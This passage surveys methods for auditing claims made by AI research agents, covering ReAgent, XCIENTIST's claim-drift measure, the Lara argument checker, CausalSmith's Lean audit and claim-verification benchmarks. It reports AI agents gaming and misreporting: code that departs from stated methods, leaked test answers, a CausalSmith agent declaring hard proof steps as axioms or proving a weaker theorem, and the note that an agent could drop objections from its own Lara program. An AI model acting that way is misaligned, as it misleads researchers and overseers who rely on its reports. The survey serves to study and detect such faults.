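To test ReAgent, Shen and colleagues used reports and code from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published AI models. They had to exclude 92 of its 188 projects, 79 of them because data or a trained model was unavailable, so the results apply only to the remaining 96. Three language models flagged possible faults, and three of the researchers decided which were real.

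They found static faults in 28 projects. The most common were methods that differed substantially from their descriptions (10 cases) and leaks of test data or answers (7 cases). Only one project had hard-coded results, and none had an invented dataset. Overt cheating was also rare in *Into the Unknown*.

The comparison included the coding agent Codex and an adapted version of an earlier auditing tool, here called Static-Audit. All three methods used the same language model. The second and third columns follow from the accuracy and recall that Shen and colleagues report:

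| Method | Faulty projects found (of 28) | Sound projects wrongly flagged (of 68) | Static accuracy | Dynamic accuracy | Both verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 78.1% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 41.7% | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 31.3% | – | – |

Static-Audit flagged almost every project, so it caught all the faulty ones. ReAgent was much more selective, but about two in five of its warnings were false. Its static accuracy is also less impressive given that a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 68 of the 96 projects (70.8%).

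The dynamic score has a similar problem. Only 33 projects reproduced their reported numbers, and the scoring treats the other three labels as equivalent. A program that always answered "not supported" would have been correct about two thirds of the time. The score is also no higher when ReAgent distinguishes a blocked run from a false claim, although this distinction is one of its main advantages for a reader.

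Eight of the 33 projects that reproduced their numbers had code that did not match their claims. All eight would have passed a rerun alone, but ReAgent's static stage caught seven. In a separate example, a report credited a lower error to one statistical technique when the program used another.

The test measures detection by project, and a project counts as detected if ReAgent flags any static fault in it. The test therefore does not show how often ReAgent assesses an individual claim correctly, or how well it would catch an invented ablation like those Miyai and colleagues found.

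### XCIENTIST and claim drift

ReAgent has to reconstruct the links between claims and code. Wang and colleagues built a research agent, XCIENTIST, that records these links as it works and specifies in advance what evidence each stage must produce.

A validation contract lists the inputs for a stage, the folders the agent may write to, the files it must produce and the conditions for finishing. One agent does the work, and a separate validator inspects the files and returns inadequate work for repair. The validator requires real output from the experiments, not just a written report of success.

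Under these requirements, software scans the code for links to files outside the project folder, the fault that crashed AutoResearchClaw's programs. The code must be able to disable each component of the proposed method, and the plan must include one test for each. A run with a missing or invalid test cannot receive full validation. Even so, the contracts do not guarantee that every test is run. In a study of memory systems for AI agents, XCIENTIST's final design answered questions better than the original, but some component tests were missing, so readers cannot tell from the records which changes produced the gain.

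Claim drift is a mismatch between a claim that the agent still presents as supported and the evidence for it. It can occur in three places:

- Between a source and an idea, for instance when a finding that holds only under certain conditions becomes a general reason for a design.
- Between an idea and the code, when the agent tests something other than the planned method.
- Between an experiment and a conclusion, for instance when the paper credits one component with a gain that came from the whole system.

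Changing the plan is not drift if the agent updates its claims to match. In XCIENTIST's traffic forecasting study, the agent's code replaced a model instead of extending it as planned. The replacement performed worse, and later versions restored the original model.

The claim drift rate, as noted earlier, counts confirmed mismatches (D) and unverifiable claims (U) together. For the N claims that need a given kind of link, it is

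(D + U) / N

Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other agents on three tasks, using a language model to extract and judge the claims. Software confirmed that the quoted evidence existed and that a report was not serving as the only evidence for itself. To accept that an agent had tested the method it described, the auditors needed a record of the run as well as the code. Each cell gives XCIENTIST's drift rate, followed by the range for the other three agents:

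| Task | Source to idea | Idea to code | Experiment to conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for AI agents | 11.6% (50.0–87.5%) | 4.1% (41.7–100%) | 5.8% (10.0–47.6%) |
| Traffic forecasting | 16.7% (57.1–87.5%) | 8.6% (81.3–100%) | 3.6% (11.1–38.1%) |
| Heat equations | 8.3% (37.5–88.9%) | 7.9% (37.5–77.3%) | 7.5% (36.8–50.0%) |

XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine comparisons, with a range of 3.6 to 16.7%. Separating the confirmed mismatches from the unverifiable claims gives a different picture. The next table combines the tasks and counts a claim once for each kind of link it needs:

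| System | Claims checked | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Unverifiable claims later found to be mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 1 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 8 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 10 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 16 |

Confirmed mismatches were rare for every system, and XCIENTIST's rate of 0.8% was almost the same as EvoScientist's 0.9%. The rate of unverifiable claims differed much more, at 7.2% for XCIENTIST and 41.8 to 58.6% for the others. Most of XCIENTIST's advantage therefore came from leaving records that the auditors could check.

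Some of that advantage may come from how Wang and colleagues prepared the audit. They linked selected XCIENTIST plans directly to its experiment folders, but used whatever research histories and literature records were available for the other systems. The systems also made different claims, and the audit does not show how much the contracts contributed.

The last column of the table comes from a follow-up in which GPT-6-Astra, with web access, searched for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable claims. It found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and left 28 unresolved. Most of the claims that couldn't be checked for lack of records were therefore sound, but about one in five of those from the three systems other than XCIENTIST was a mismatch. Adding the new mismatches to those from the first audit brings the confirmed mismatch rate to 1.1% for XCIENTIST and between 8.1% and 18.9% for the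 others. This is better evidence than the drift rate that XCIENTIST's claims were more accurate, though it depends on the judgement of a single language model.

Human reviewers then checked 20 of the automated verdicts, kept 14, and changed six in the claim's favour. Five claims judged unverifiable became supported after the reviewers found records of the runs, and one apparent mismatch was resolved when they clarified what the claim covered. The automated audit therefore seems to have been too strict, but 20 selected claims are too few to show by how much. Wang and colleagues left the published drift rates unchanged.

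## Checking whether the evidence licenses the conclusion

Suppose a paper reports an accuracy of 0.74 for a new method and 0.71 for an older one. Even if both numbers match the paper's table, come from the right runs and can be reproduced by rerunning the code, the conclusion that the new method is better might be unjustified. The new method could have had more tuning or an easier test set, or the test could have been too small to distinguish a difference of 0.03 from chance.

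*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) uses these two scores to introduce Lara, a language for writing research arguments in a form that a program can check. A person or an AI agent declares the claims, the evidence, the reasoning that connects them and any known objections. Fixed code then computes the status of each claim. The material for a Lara program can come from records in the Agent-Native Research Artifact format, which was proposed in a paper that also has Liu as first author.

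Research arguments are defeasible, meaning that a later discovery can stop an argument from being a good reason for its conclusion even if all its premises are still true. By contrast, no later discovery can overturn a theorem that a proof checker has accepted unless somebody gives up an axiom. Because research arguments are defeasible, Lara checks separately whether an argument is complete and whether it survives the objections to it.

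### The parts of a Lara program

Each claim pairs a sentence with a formal target, a short expression in a fixed vocabulary. For "Method M improves accuracy on distribution D", the target is improves(M, accuracy, D), where D is the population of cases that the test data come from. An argument supports the claim only if its conclusion matches the target, apart from trivial differences in notation, so the checker never has to decide whether one statement implies another. A person signs the pairing of sentence and target, and the checker accepts it without checking it.

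An evidence entry contains one proposition, such as "experiment 3 found a positive effect of M on accuracy". It also records the proposition's source, the file or table row where it appears, and whether somebody observed, attested to, assumed or certified it.

Inference schemes are the permitted ways of getting from evidence to a conclusion. Strict schemes are deductive, like the step that compares 0.71 with 0.74. Defeasible schemes give only provisional support, and each comes with critical questions about how the reasoning could go wrong. The idea comes from the philosopher Douglas Walton and others who catalogued everyday forms of argument. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) gives the example of accepting a claim because its source is in a position to know it. The critical questions are whether the source is in that position, is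 honest, and did make the claim.

In that tradition, a critical question mainly points a critic towards a possible counterargument. Lara shifts the burden to the author, who must answer every mandatory question with evidence before the argument counts at all. The scheme for a controlled experiment looks like this:

| Part of the scheme | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | An experiment found an effect of M on accuracy in D |
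| Mandatory question 1 | Did the experimenters assign units at random? |
| Mandatory question 2 | Did the sample have adequate power (a good chance of detecting a real effect)? |
| Mandatory question 3 | Does the effect hold outside D? |
| Exception | A shift in the distribution removes the effect |
| Conclusion | M improves accuracy on D |

Objections are arguments too, and the author has to declare which part of another argument each one attacks:

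| Objection | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | A premise | The two scores come from different test sets, so they are not comparable |
| Undercutting | The step from the premises to the conclusion | The effect disappears when the distribution shifts |
| Rebutting | The conclusion | A replication found no improvement |

An undercutting objection has to establish the exception named in the scheme, and a rebuttal works only between conclusions listed as contrary. Objections can undermine the premises of a strict step but can't undercut or rebut the step itself.

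A versioned policy contains the schemes, questions, exceptions and contraries, and a Lara program can use the policy but not alter it. An agent therefore can't remove a difficult question to get its claim accepted.

### Deciding which arguments survive

The procedure for finding supported claims in a claim graph ignores objections. To include them, Lara uses a method from Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a theory of when an argument is acceptable given the arguments that attack it. The version in Lara, grounded evaluation, has four steps:

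1. Accept every argument that no other argument attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. Any remaining argument is undecided.

In symbols, let A be the set of arguments. For any set S of them, define

F(S) = {a ∈ A : some member of S attacks each attacker of a}

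Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives a set that grows until it reaches the least fixed point, G. An argument is accepted if it is in G and rejected if a member of G attacks it.

Suppose five arguments arise about the electricity example:

| | Argument | Attacked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The error fell from 50 to 45, so temperature data improve forecasts in Northby | B | Accepted in round 2 |
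| B | The agent tuned the temperature model for longer, so the comparison was unfair | C | Rejected |
| C | The log shows equal tuning for both models | – | Accepted in round 1 |
| D | The test weeks were unusually mild | E | Undecided |
| E | The test weeks were typical | D | Undecided |

Argument C restores A by defeating A's attacker. D and E attack only each other, so grounded evaluation leaves both undecided. If D also attacked A, then A would be undecided too.

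A claim can have several arguments behind it, so Lara combines their results into one of four statuses:

| Status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Gap | No complete argument supports the claim |
| Justified | At least one supporting argument is accepted |
| Contested | No supporting argument is accepted, but at least one is undecided |
| Defeated | Complete supporting arguments exist, and all of them are rejected |

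A gap is like an unsupported node in a plain claim graph, but a claim backed by a good experiment is also a gap if a mandatory question has no answer.

Dung's theory also allows other ways of evaluating the same arguments, but He and Liu chose grounded evaluation because it always gives exactly one acceptable set, whereas some of the others can give several or none. They also chose it because it takes a manageable amount of computation and accepts an argument only if it has a defence against every attacker.

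Language models would be a poor substitute for the fixed code. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on 1,440 problems about formal arguments of this kind and scored the answers with a symbolic program. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completely solved 45.0% of the problems, with 57.5% on the simplest third and 35.0% on the third with the most elaborate structure. However, many of the tasks are harder than working out a status, such as constructing an argument that defeats a claim, so the score doesn't isolate the step that Lara's code performs.

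### One claim in two runs

The main example in *Beyond Natural Language* has two claims. The empirical claim is that method M improves accuracy on distribution D, and the arithmetic claim is that 0.71 is less than 0.74. The research record also contains a dead end, an experiment in which the improvement vanished after the distribution shifted.

In run 1, the author has evidence of the effect, of random assignment and of adequate power, but nothing to show that the effect holds outside D. The checker rejects any program that contains an argument with an unanswered mandatory question, so the author has to leave the argument out, and the empirical claim becomes a gap. The dead end is among the evidence entries, but there is no argument for it to attack.

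In run 2, the author adds evidence that the effect holds outside D, which completes the argument. The author also declares the dead end as an undercutting objection. The objection is unanswered, so it defeats the claim.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of random assignment and power | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence that the effect holds outside D | No | Yes |
| Distribution-shift objection | Not declared | Declared, succeeds |
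| "M improves accuracy on D" | Gap | Defeated |
| "0.71 is less than 0.74" | Justified | Justified |

An author whose claim has a gap has to find the missing evidence, while an author whose claim is defeated has to answer an objection. Neither status shows that the claim is false. An objection that defeats a claim may only have removed a reason to believe it, without contradicting it in the sense used earlier.

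Run 2 contains one piece of evidence that the effect holds outside D and another that it vanished there. The checker doesn't compare their strength. The objection prevails because the run contains no counterargument to it, so an author who considered the objection weak would have to declare one.

The policy in this example is also demanding, because it requires evidence from outside D for a claim that is only about D. He and Liu acknowledge that this is a policy choice. ARATest is more lenient and lets a claim hold despite a reversal outside the stated scope. A dead end like the one in run 2 could therefore defeat a claim under this policy but not under ARATest.

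The two claims in this example have separate arguments. In another of He and Liu's programs, the premises of the empirical claim include the arithmetic and an entry stating that the two scores are comparable. An audit of the experimental settings then undermines that entry, which defeats the claim that the new system is better but leaves the inequality justified. The arithmetic can also limit the conclusion. If the scores were equal, the checker would allow "at least as good" but not "better".

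### Reviews, replies and disagreements

In a longer example, He and Liu use APT, the pruning method whose paper misstated its speed. They wrote both the reviews and the authors' reply themselves, so the example shows how statuses change but not how real reviewers argue.

| Claim | Submission | After the reviews | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT performs well on a set of language benchmarks | Justified | Defeated | Justified |
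| One component of APT contributes to its performance | Gap | Gap | Justified |
| APT needs little memory during training | Justified | Defeated | Defeated |

The reviewers attack the benchmark claim twice, by disputing that the testing protocol was fixed and by citing a replication with the opposite result. The reply defeats both attacks, which restores the original argument. The component claim initially has a gap in its evidence, because the policy requires a measure of variation between runs and the experiment had only one run. The reply supplies that measure and the argument that uses it. The reply contains no defence of the memory claim, so that claim stays defeated.

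Lara can also separate real disagreements from apparent ones if the formal targets include the experimental setting. If two papers studying the same setting disagree about whether APT is more accurate than a rival, their arguments rebut each other and both claims are contested. When He and Liu encoded opposite conclusions about another pruning method, one for a BERT model and one for a Llama model, the checker found no conflict and both were justified. Separating disagreements this way depends on the author labelling the settings correctly.

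### Sixty claims from research artifacts

He and Liu also applied Lara to 60 claims from 27 research artifacts, some made from published papers and some generated by agents. Of the 60, 48 were gaps, nine were justified, three were defeated and none were contested.

These figures describe the encodings more than the research. The encodings rest on a single pass of machine annotation over each artifact, which chose schemes, judged which questions had answers and looked for possible objections. No human had reviewed the results. A second machine pass relabelled the type of 18 claims without access to the first labels, and the two passes agreed on 14.

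Agents also produced all 38 evidence entries behind the complete arguments. Eighteen were observations and 20 were attested statements. Only 15 of the entries pointed directly to a table, figure, equation or theorem in a paper. A "justified" verdict therefore means that an agent's own account of the evidence met the policy's requirements.

The number of gaps depends heavily on how many questions the policy makes mandatory, because one unanswered mandatory question is enough to create a gap. The 60 claims had 176 mandatory questions, about three each, and the artifacts contained answers to 105 of them (60%). If each of three questions had an independent 60% chance of being answered, about 22% of the claims (0.6³) would have a complete argument. The actual share was 20%. Optional questions went unanswered more often (39 of 73), but created no gaps.

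The checker confirmed, for example, that the score dropped when the researchers removed the APT component, but the claim remained a gap because the artifact had no measure of variation. Many reviewers would want that measure, but a policy that didn't require it could accept the argument on the same evidence. A gap rate therefore means little unless readers know the policy behind it. He and Liu caution that a gap doesn't show that the original investigation lacked support.

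Recorded objections were rare. Most of the 194 classified dead ends in the artifacts were alternatives that the researchers had tried and rejected. Only four were candidates for an undercutting objection, and only one of those defeated a claim. The sample contained three valid objections, all against the three defeated claims, so the nine justified claims had faced none. The study does not show whether this is because the research had few problems or because nobody wrote them down.

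### What the proofs guarantee

He and Liu prove a number of results about Lara, nearly all of them in the proof checker Lean. The main guarantees are:

- The checker always finishes, and it gives the same answer for the same inputs.
- It lists exactly the evidence entries that each argument uses. For steps that a separate proof tool certifies, the list includes every premise used, though it may contain extra ones.
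- The computed status of each claim agrees with a direct reading of the declared arguments and objections.
- Two claims that the policy lists as contrary are never both justified, as long as the policy meets certain restrictions.

A policy can quarantine evidence entries judged unreliable, which removes every argument that uses them. If one of those arguments was an objection, the claim it attacked could then look justified. Lara reports such a claim as "evidence-blocked". He and Liu prove that any claim the checker publishes as justified after a quarantine would also be justified if the excluded entries were restored.

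The proofs apply to the version of the checker written in Lean, but the working version is a separate program written in Haskell. When He and Liu ran both on 673 inputs that produce a verdict and 66 malformed ones, the outputs matched every time. This is good evidence that the two agree, but it isn't a proof. They also tested whether the rules matter by switching them off on 655 inputs, many with planted faults. Without the rule on mandatory questions, the checker accepted 18 incomplete programs that it should have rejected. Without the rule that contrary arguments need a declared attack between them, it accepted five more.

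None of the proofs shows that the formal target means the same as the sentence, that the evidence is accurate or that the policy contains the right questions. The checker also can't add an objection that the author left out. Deleting the two lines in run 2 that turn the dead end into an objection would make the empirical claim justified, even though the dead end would still be listed as evidence. An agent that writes its own Lara program can therefore record its failures without letting them count against its claims.

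### Checking the statement as well as the proof

Theorems avoid the problem of missing objections because a valid proof can't be undercut, but a proof can be valid and still prove something other than what the paper claims. *Causal Smith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a system that proposes and proves new theorems in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, and checks every proof with Lean. Lean accepted a proof from one run in which an agent had declared the hard steps to be axioms, and from another in which it had altered an assumption and proved a weaker result than the paper stated.

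CausalSmith therefore has a separate audit of what each theorem states:

1. Language models work out the result in ordinary mathematical language and store it as a graph of definitions, assumptions, lemmas and theorems.
2. After reviews of novelty and correctness, the system freezes the wording of each statement.
3. An agent writes a Lean version of every statement, leaving the proofs blank.
4. Language models compare each Lean version with the frozen wording. The two must have equivalent assumptions and equivalent conclusions, with neither stronger than the other.
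5. An agent fills in the proofs, and Lean checks them. Software scans for unproved steps and for assumptions that no proof uses.
6. Two models from different developers, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, independently compare every statement again.

The frozen wording prevents an agent from adjusting the claim to fit what it managed to prove. If the Lean version is wrong, the agent has to correct it. If the claim itself is false, it goes back to the first step for a new derivation and new reviews. When a statement changes, everything that depends on it also goes back for review.

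Fixed rules can detect only some of the possible faults:

| Fault | Example | How CausalSmith looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | The theorem is valid but concerns a different proposition | Language models compare it with the frozen wording |
| Empty statement | A definition is true of everything, so the theorem holds trivially | Language models check that the definition has real content |
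| Unproved step | An agent declares a lemma as an axiom | Software scans the code |
| Too narrow | The theorem fixes a constant that the claim left general | Language models compare it with the frozen wording, and software flags unused assumptions |

Of CausalSmith's 144 recorded runs, 14 produced an accepted result, 59 produced sound mathematics that the system's reviewers judged insufficiently novel, and 71 failed. The strongest accepted result, on how precisely researchers can estimate an average treatment effect, closes a gap left by an earlier paper. Half of this result is a lower bound that CausalSmith took from that paper and did not prove. The Lean version lists the bound as an assumption, so a reader can see that the theorem depends on it.

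The audit is much less certain than the proofs. Language models wrote both the frozen wording and the Lean version, and language models compared them, with no human-written version as a reference. Tan and Syrgkanis write at one point that the audit "guarantees" the match, but they say in their limitations that they have not estimated how often it errs. CausalSmith still does more to check the match than Lara, which relies on one person's signature and never re-examines it. Tan and Syrgkanis also publish each theorem beside its Lean version so that readers can compare the two and mark individual statements as verified. In the paper they use as an illustration, readers had verified 12 of the 22 statements.

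## Turning a natural-language sentence into a checkable claim

A fixed rule's verdict depends on how the sentence is matched to the recorded values. Two reasonable ways of matching the same sentence to the same table can lead to opposite verdicts.

Suppose an agent trains an image classifier called M and writes: "M consistently outperforms strong baselines, suggesting that it learns causal features." Its paper gives the accuracy, in percent, of M, an older method P and a recent method R on three sets of images:

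| | Photos | Sketches | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 82 | 71 | 64 |
| P | 78 | 65 | 60 |
| R | 80 | 73 | 61 |

"Outperforms" translates easily into a comparison of cells, provided that accuracy is the intended measure. "Strong baselines" requires a choice of rows, and "consistently" requires a choice of cases:

| Strong baselines | Meaning of "consistently" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P | On every dataset | Holds |
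| P and R | On every dataset | Violated |
| P and R | On most datasets | Holds |
| P and R | In every repeated run | None, because the table has one value per dataset |

The arithmetic is correct in every row, and the table can't settle which row the agent meant.

No table of this kind can show whether the second half of the sentence is true. In a photo of a cow, a causal feature would be the animal's shape, not the grass that usually surrounds it. A classifier that relied on grass could produce the same accuracies. Testing the explanation would take a different experiment, such as showing M photos of cows on a beach, and someone would still have to judge whether the result was enough to support it.

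A checker therefore has five things to do before it can run a rule, and a mistake in each affects the verdict differently:

| Step | Mistake | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Find the claims | Overlooking one | Nobody checks it |
| Split compound sentences | Leaving the sentence whole | Evidence for the comparison also appears to support the explanation |
| Bind words to quantities and cases | Choosing the wrong rows or measure | The calculation is right but tests another claim |
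| Fix the scope | Too narrow, or too wide | An overclaim passes, or a sound claim fails |
| Fix the strength | Too weak, or too strong | An overstatement passes, or a cautious claim fails |

### Finding the claims

Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Validate Science?*, tested the first step with a benchmark called CLAIM-Bench. Researchers marked the claims and the supporting evidence in 100 machine learning papers from 2024, and six language models then tried to find the same passages. The scores are F1 values, which combine precision (the share of extracted passages that are correct) with recall (the share of correct passages that the model found). A second group of annotators re-marked 30 of the papers, so the models' scores can be set against agreement between people:

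| | Claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, F1 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between annotators, F1 | 0.755 | 0.659 |
| Agreement between annotators, Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.30 |

GPT-4-Turbo had the best evidence score, but its precision was only 0.34, so the annotators had not marked about two-thirds of the passages it returned. Asking about one claim at a time raised recall but also added noise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned 639 claim–evidence pairs this way, compared with 174 when it worked through the paper in three passes.

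These models are well out of date, and current ones would probably score higher, but the disagreement between annotators would remain. A kappa of 0.30 means trained researchers often marked different passages as the evidence for the same claim, so a perfect score on this benchmark would partly reflect one group of annotators' habits.

A claim can also span several sentences. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* points out that a paper's central claims often recur in slightly different forms in the abstract, introduction, results and conclusion, and that a limitation may appear in one paragraph without qualifying the claims it affects. The agent's paper might mention three pages later that R used extra training data and is not a fair comparison. A checker that extracted only the original sentence would miss this and might count R's win on sketches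 against M.

### Splitting compound sentences

The example sentence contains a comparison, an explanation and a link between them. If a checker treats it as one unit, the numbers in the table can make the whole sentence look supported. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) repeatedly found multi-part statements that passed on evidence for only one part.

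Splitting a sentence too far causes the opposite problem. The fragment "It learns causal features" no longer names the method, and without the word "suggesting" it turns a cautious remark into a flat assertion. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) mainly targets this loss of context. It keeps the parts but also scores each piece of evidence against the full claim.

*VetScore* (2026), a study of AI answers to veterinary questions, manually checked 120 passages that had been split into claims and found problems in 11. Five had shifted slightly in meaning, three were not fully split, two contained an unresolved word such as "it", and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting these problems barely changed the scores. The error rate could be higher for research papers, because a sentence that combines a comparison with its interpretation may be harder to split than veterinary advice.

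Splitting a claim cleanly doesn't guarantee a better verdict. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that how finely a claim is split changes the results, but no setting helps every verification model. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators highlighted the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each part. A language model then judged each whole rumour. In one condition it saw each part with its own highlighted evidence, and in another it saw the complete evidence repeated after every part.

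Splitting claims significantly improved the verdicts only when each part was given its matched evidence. Repeating all the evidence for each part gave no improvement and often made the verdicts worse, including on two other fact-checking collections. Rumours differ greatly from research papers, but the result supports having agents record a separate dependency for each part of a claim, because that record supplies the matched evidence directly.

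### Implied comparisons, vague praise and scope

Once a comparison is self-contained, its terms must still be matched to values. *SciLens* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for claims about a single table or figure. A language model divides the claim into central parts, such as values, rankings and directions of difference, and background parts, such as mechanisms and motivations. It links each central part to particular rows, columns and cells, or to the axes and legend of a figure. SciLens accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every central part.

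SciLens also applies qualifiers such as "all", "only" and "best" strictly, and judges those such as "usually" and "slightly" by the main trend. "Consistently" could belong to either group. M's loss to R on sketches would be enough to refute the claim if the word is read strictly, but not if it is read as a trend.

On 747 claim-evidence pairs, SciLens reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 for the two verdicts) of 79.2%, compared with 76.0% for the same model with a single prompt. A harder measure groups examples with different evidence, some of it altered, and counts a group as correct only if every verdict in it is right. SciLens scored 63.1% on this measure, compared with 54.8% for the single prompt. It therefore made at least one mistake in more than a third of the groups, even though it was given the extracted claim and the right table or figure.

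SciLens leaves the background parts of a sentence unchecked unless the evidence directly contradicts them. That is sensible when the evidence is a table, which can't confirm a mechanism. But SciLens gives one verdict for the whole sentence, so it could label the example "supported" without testing the causal explanation. A report to a reader would need a separate verdict for each half.

Vague praise is harder to handle. *DecMetrics* (2025) recommends removing content that nobody could verify, since counting it as unsupported would penalise a text unfairly. This works for the paper's own examples, illustrations and hypotheticals, but not for "strong" when it describes baselines. The agent's paper gives the word no measurable definition, yet the verdict depends on which baselines it covers, and deleting it would extend the claim to all baselines. Phrases such as "competitive accuracy" leave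 out even more, because they imply a comparison without naming a competing method.

Scope mismatches are common in real literature. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SciFact-Open*, tested systems for checking biomedical claims against a collection of 500,000 abstracts. The best systems of the time lost at least 15 points of F1 compared with an earlier test on about 5,000 abstracts. Those scores are now history, but the researchers also examined 206 pairs of claim and relevant abstract, and in 91 of them (44%) the two differed in scope:

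| Relation of the evidence to the claim | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same scope | 115 |
| More specific | 53 |
| More general | 18 |
| Closely related but different | 20 |

One claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the supporting abstract covered only women with gynaecological cancer. A checker that ignored this difference in scope would have accepted a claim about all patients based on evidence about one group. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had evidence both for and against them, often because the abstracts covered different cases.

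### Hedges and causal wording

"Suggesting" weakens the second half of the example, but the agent still asserts that the accuracies are some evidence for causal features. A checker that ignores the hedge will test whether M does learn such features, and may reject the sentence over a stronger claim than the agent made. But if the checker exempts hedged claims from testing, it will accept anything that follows "suggesting".

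*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a four-level scale for causal wording, which distinguishes "X is associated with Y" from a conditional statement such as "X might cause Y under circumstance Z". ChatGPT had particular trouble classifying hedged conditional claims in a 2023 test cited in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026). That paper also notes that confident language alone doesn't establish that a claim is overstated, since the evidence may justify the confidence.

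A list of suspicious words is only a rough guide to whether a claim is overstated. In *RIGOURATE* (2026), claims that were more overstated contained more words such as "will", "fully" and "exactly", but slightly fewer verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate". Suggestions and conditions appeared in fewer than 5% of the claims. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model found hedges in nearly all articles in most fields. The two studies measured different things in different collections, so both results can be true. An article may hedge somewhere even if most of its claims do not, and a checker that extracts one sentence will then lose the caution expressed in another.

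### Whether a source exists and whether it supports the sentence

The agent could defend the word "strong" by citing a survey that ranks R first among published methods. A database lookup can establish that the survey exists, but someone has to read it to tell whether it ranks R first, and on which task. Human authors often misreport their sources too. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites a review of medical articles, which put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%. In most of those errors, the source failed to support the statement, contradicted it or was unrelated.

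Samsonau's tool, sciwrite-lint, runs on the researcher's own computer and checks whether each cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim. To check existence, it looks up each reference by its identifier and tests whether two identifiers in the same entry lead to different papers. To check support, it searches the cited paper for the sections closest to the claim and gives them to a small language model. If the model finds no support, the tool narrows the text to specific sentences and runs the model again.

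Samsonau inserted 68 citations and cross-references that pointed to nothing, and the tool's purely structural checks found 67 with no false alarms. The full set of checks was much less reliable. On 27 papers it produced 1,755 warnings, 1,334 of them about references it could not find. Another language model reviewed 379 of the warnings and labelled 14% correct, 60% false and 26% uncertain.

Many references had no identifier, so the tool had to search by title and often matched the wrong paper. Even checking whether a paper exists is simple only after someone has matched the printed reference to one database entry. Samsonau has since replaced the title search with a method that also weighs authors, year and venue, but he measured the false alarms before making that change. He gives no accuracy figure for the support check, which is the check that matters most for a sentence like the agent's.

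Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, do measure support. Their system works in two stages:

1. GPT-5.4 reads the abstract of the cited paper and answers "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough information". Either of the first two answers is final.
2. If the abstract isn't enough, the system retrieves the full text, selects the two passages most similar to the claim and has GPT-4 decide.

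On the test set, DeepSciVerify scored 86.7 in micro-F1 (here the same as the percentage of correct answers), and GPT-4 with the abstract alone scored 82.2. The test set has only 91 items, so the difference is about four items. The contradictions were also artificial, because a language model produced them by negating real citation sentences. A negated sentence is probably easier to catch than a real citation that slightly overstates its source's findings.

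The models' errors are more informative than the final score. When the only choices were "supports" and "contradicts", the best model scored 93.2. Adding "not enough information" as a third choice lowered every model's score. In a larger sample of 565 items, GPT-5.4 gave that answer for a third of the claims that the abstract supported, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a third of the claims for which the abstract was insufficient. DeepSciVerify puts GPT-5.4, the more cautious model, first because a "not enough information" answer leads to a search of the full text, whereas in a system that checked only the abstract, giving that answer for a supported claim would be an error.

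### Sending doubtful claims back to the author

A drafting tool can leave some claims undecided, as long as it sends the doubtful ones to a person. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) test this approach in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*. An AI agent receives a claim with its evidence and records in a ledger whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, is mixed or is missing. It also records a confidence level and a short reason. Every claim without clear support goes back to the author.

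The test used 2,335 claims from three public collections, covering general fact-checking, climate and science. The agent chose the right relation for 1,579 of them, an accuracy of 0.676. Labeling every claim as supported would have given an accuracy of 0.385. Of the 1,435 claims that needed review, the agent sent back 1,270, a recall of 0.885. It also sent back 295 of the 900 supported claims.

Of the 770 claims the agent let through, 165 (21%) needed review. The agent was weakest on mixed evidence, identifying only 44 of 192 cases. The example sentence would have mixed evidence if "strong baselines" includes R and "consistently" means every dataset, because the table supports part of the comparison and contradicts another part.

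The author's workload depends on how many claims are faulty. Suppose the same rates apply to a draft with 100 claims, 10 of them faulty. The agent would send back about 38 claims, including nine of the faulty ones. That is less work than reviewing all 100, but about three in four warnings would be unnecessary.

The benchmark also leaves out much of the difficulty. The agent received each claim as a separate statement with its evidence attached, so it didn't have to split sentences into claims or search for evidence. The collections are public, so the training data for the agent's model may also include some of the answers.

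### The regress

Suppose that, instead of asking a model whether the evidence supports a sentence, the agent writes an exact claim, such as "the accuracy of M is higher than that of P and R on every dataset". Fixed code can now give a certain answer. But can anyone be certain that the exact claim means the same as the sentence? The difficulty has the form of a regress:

1. Let s be the sentence and f the formal claim that stands for it. Fixed code can determine whether f holds in the record.
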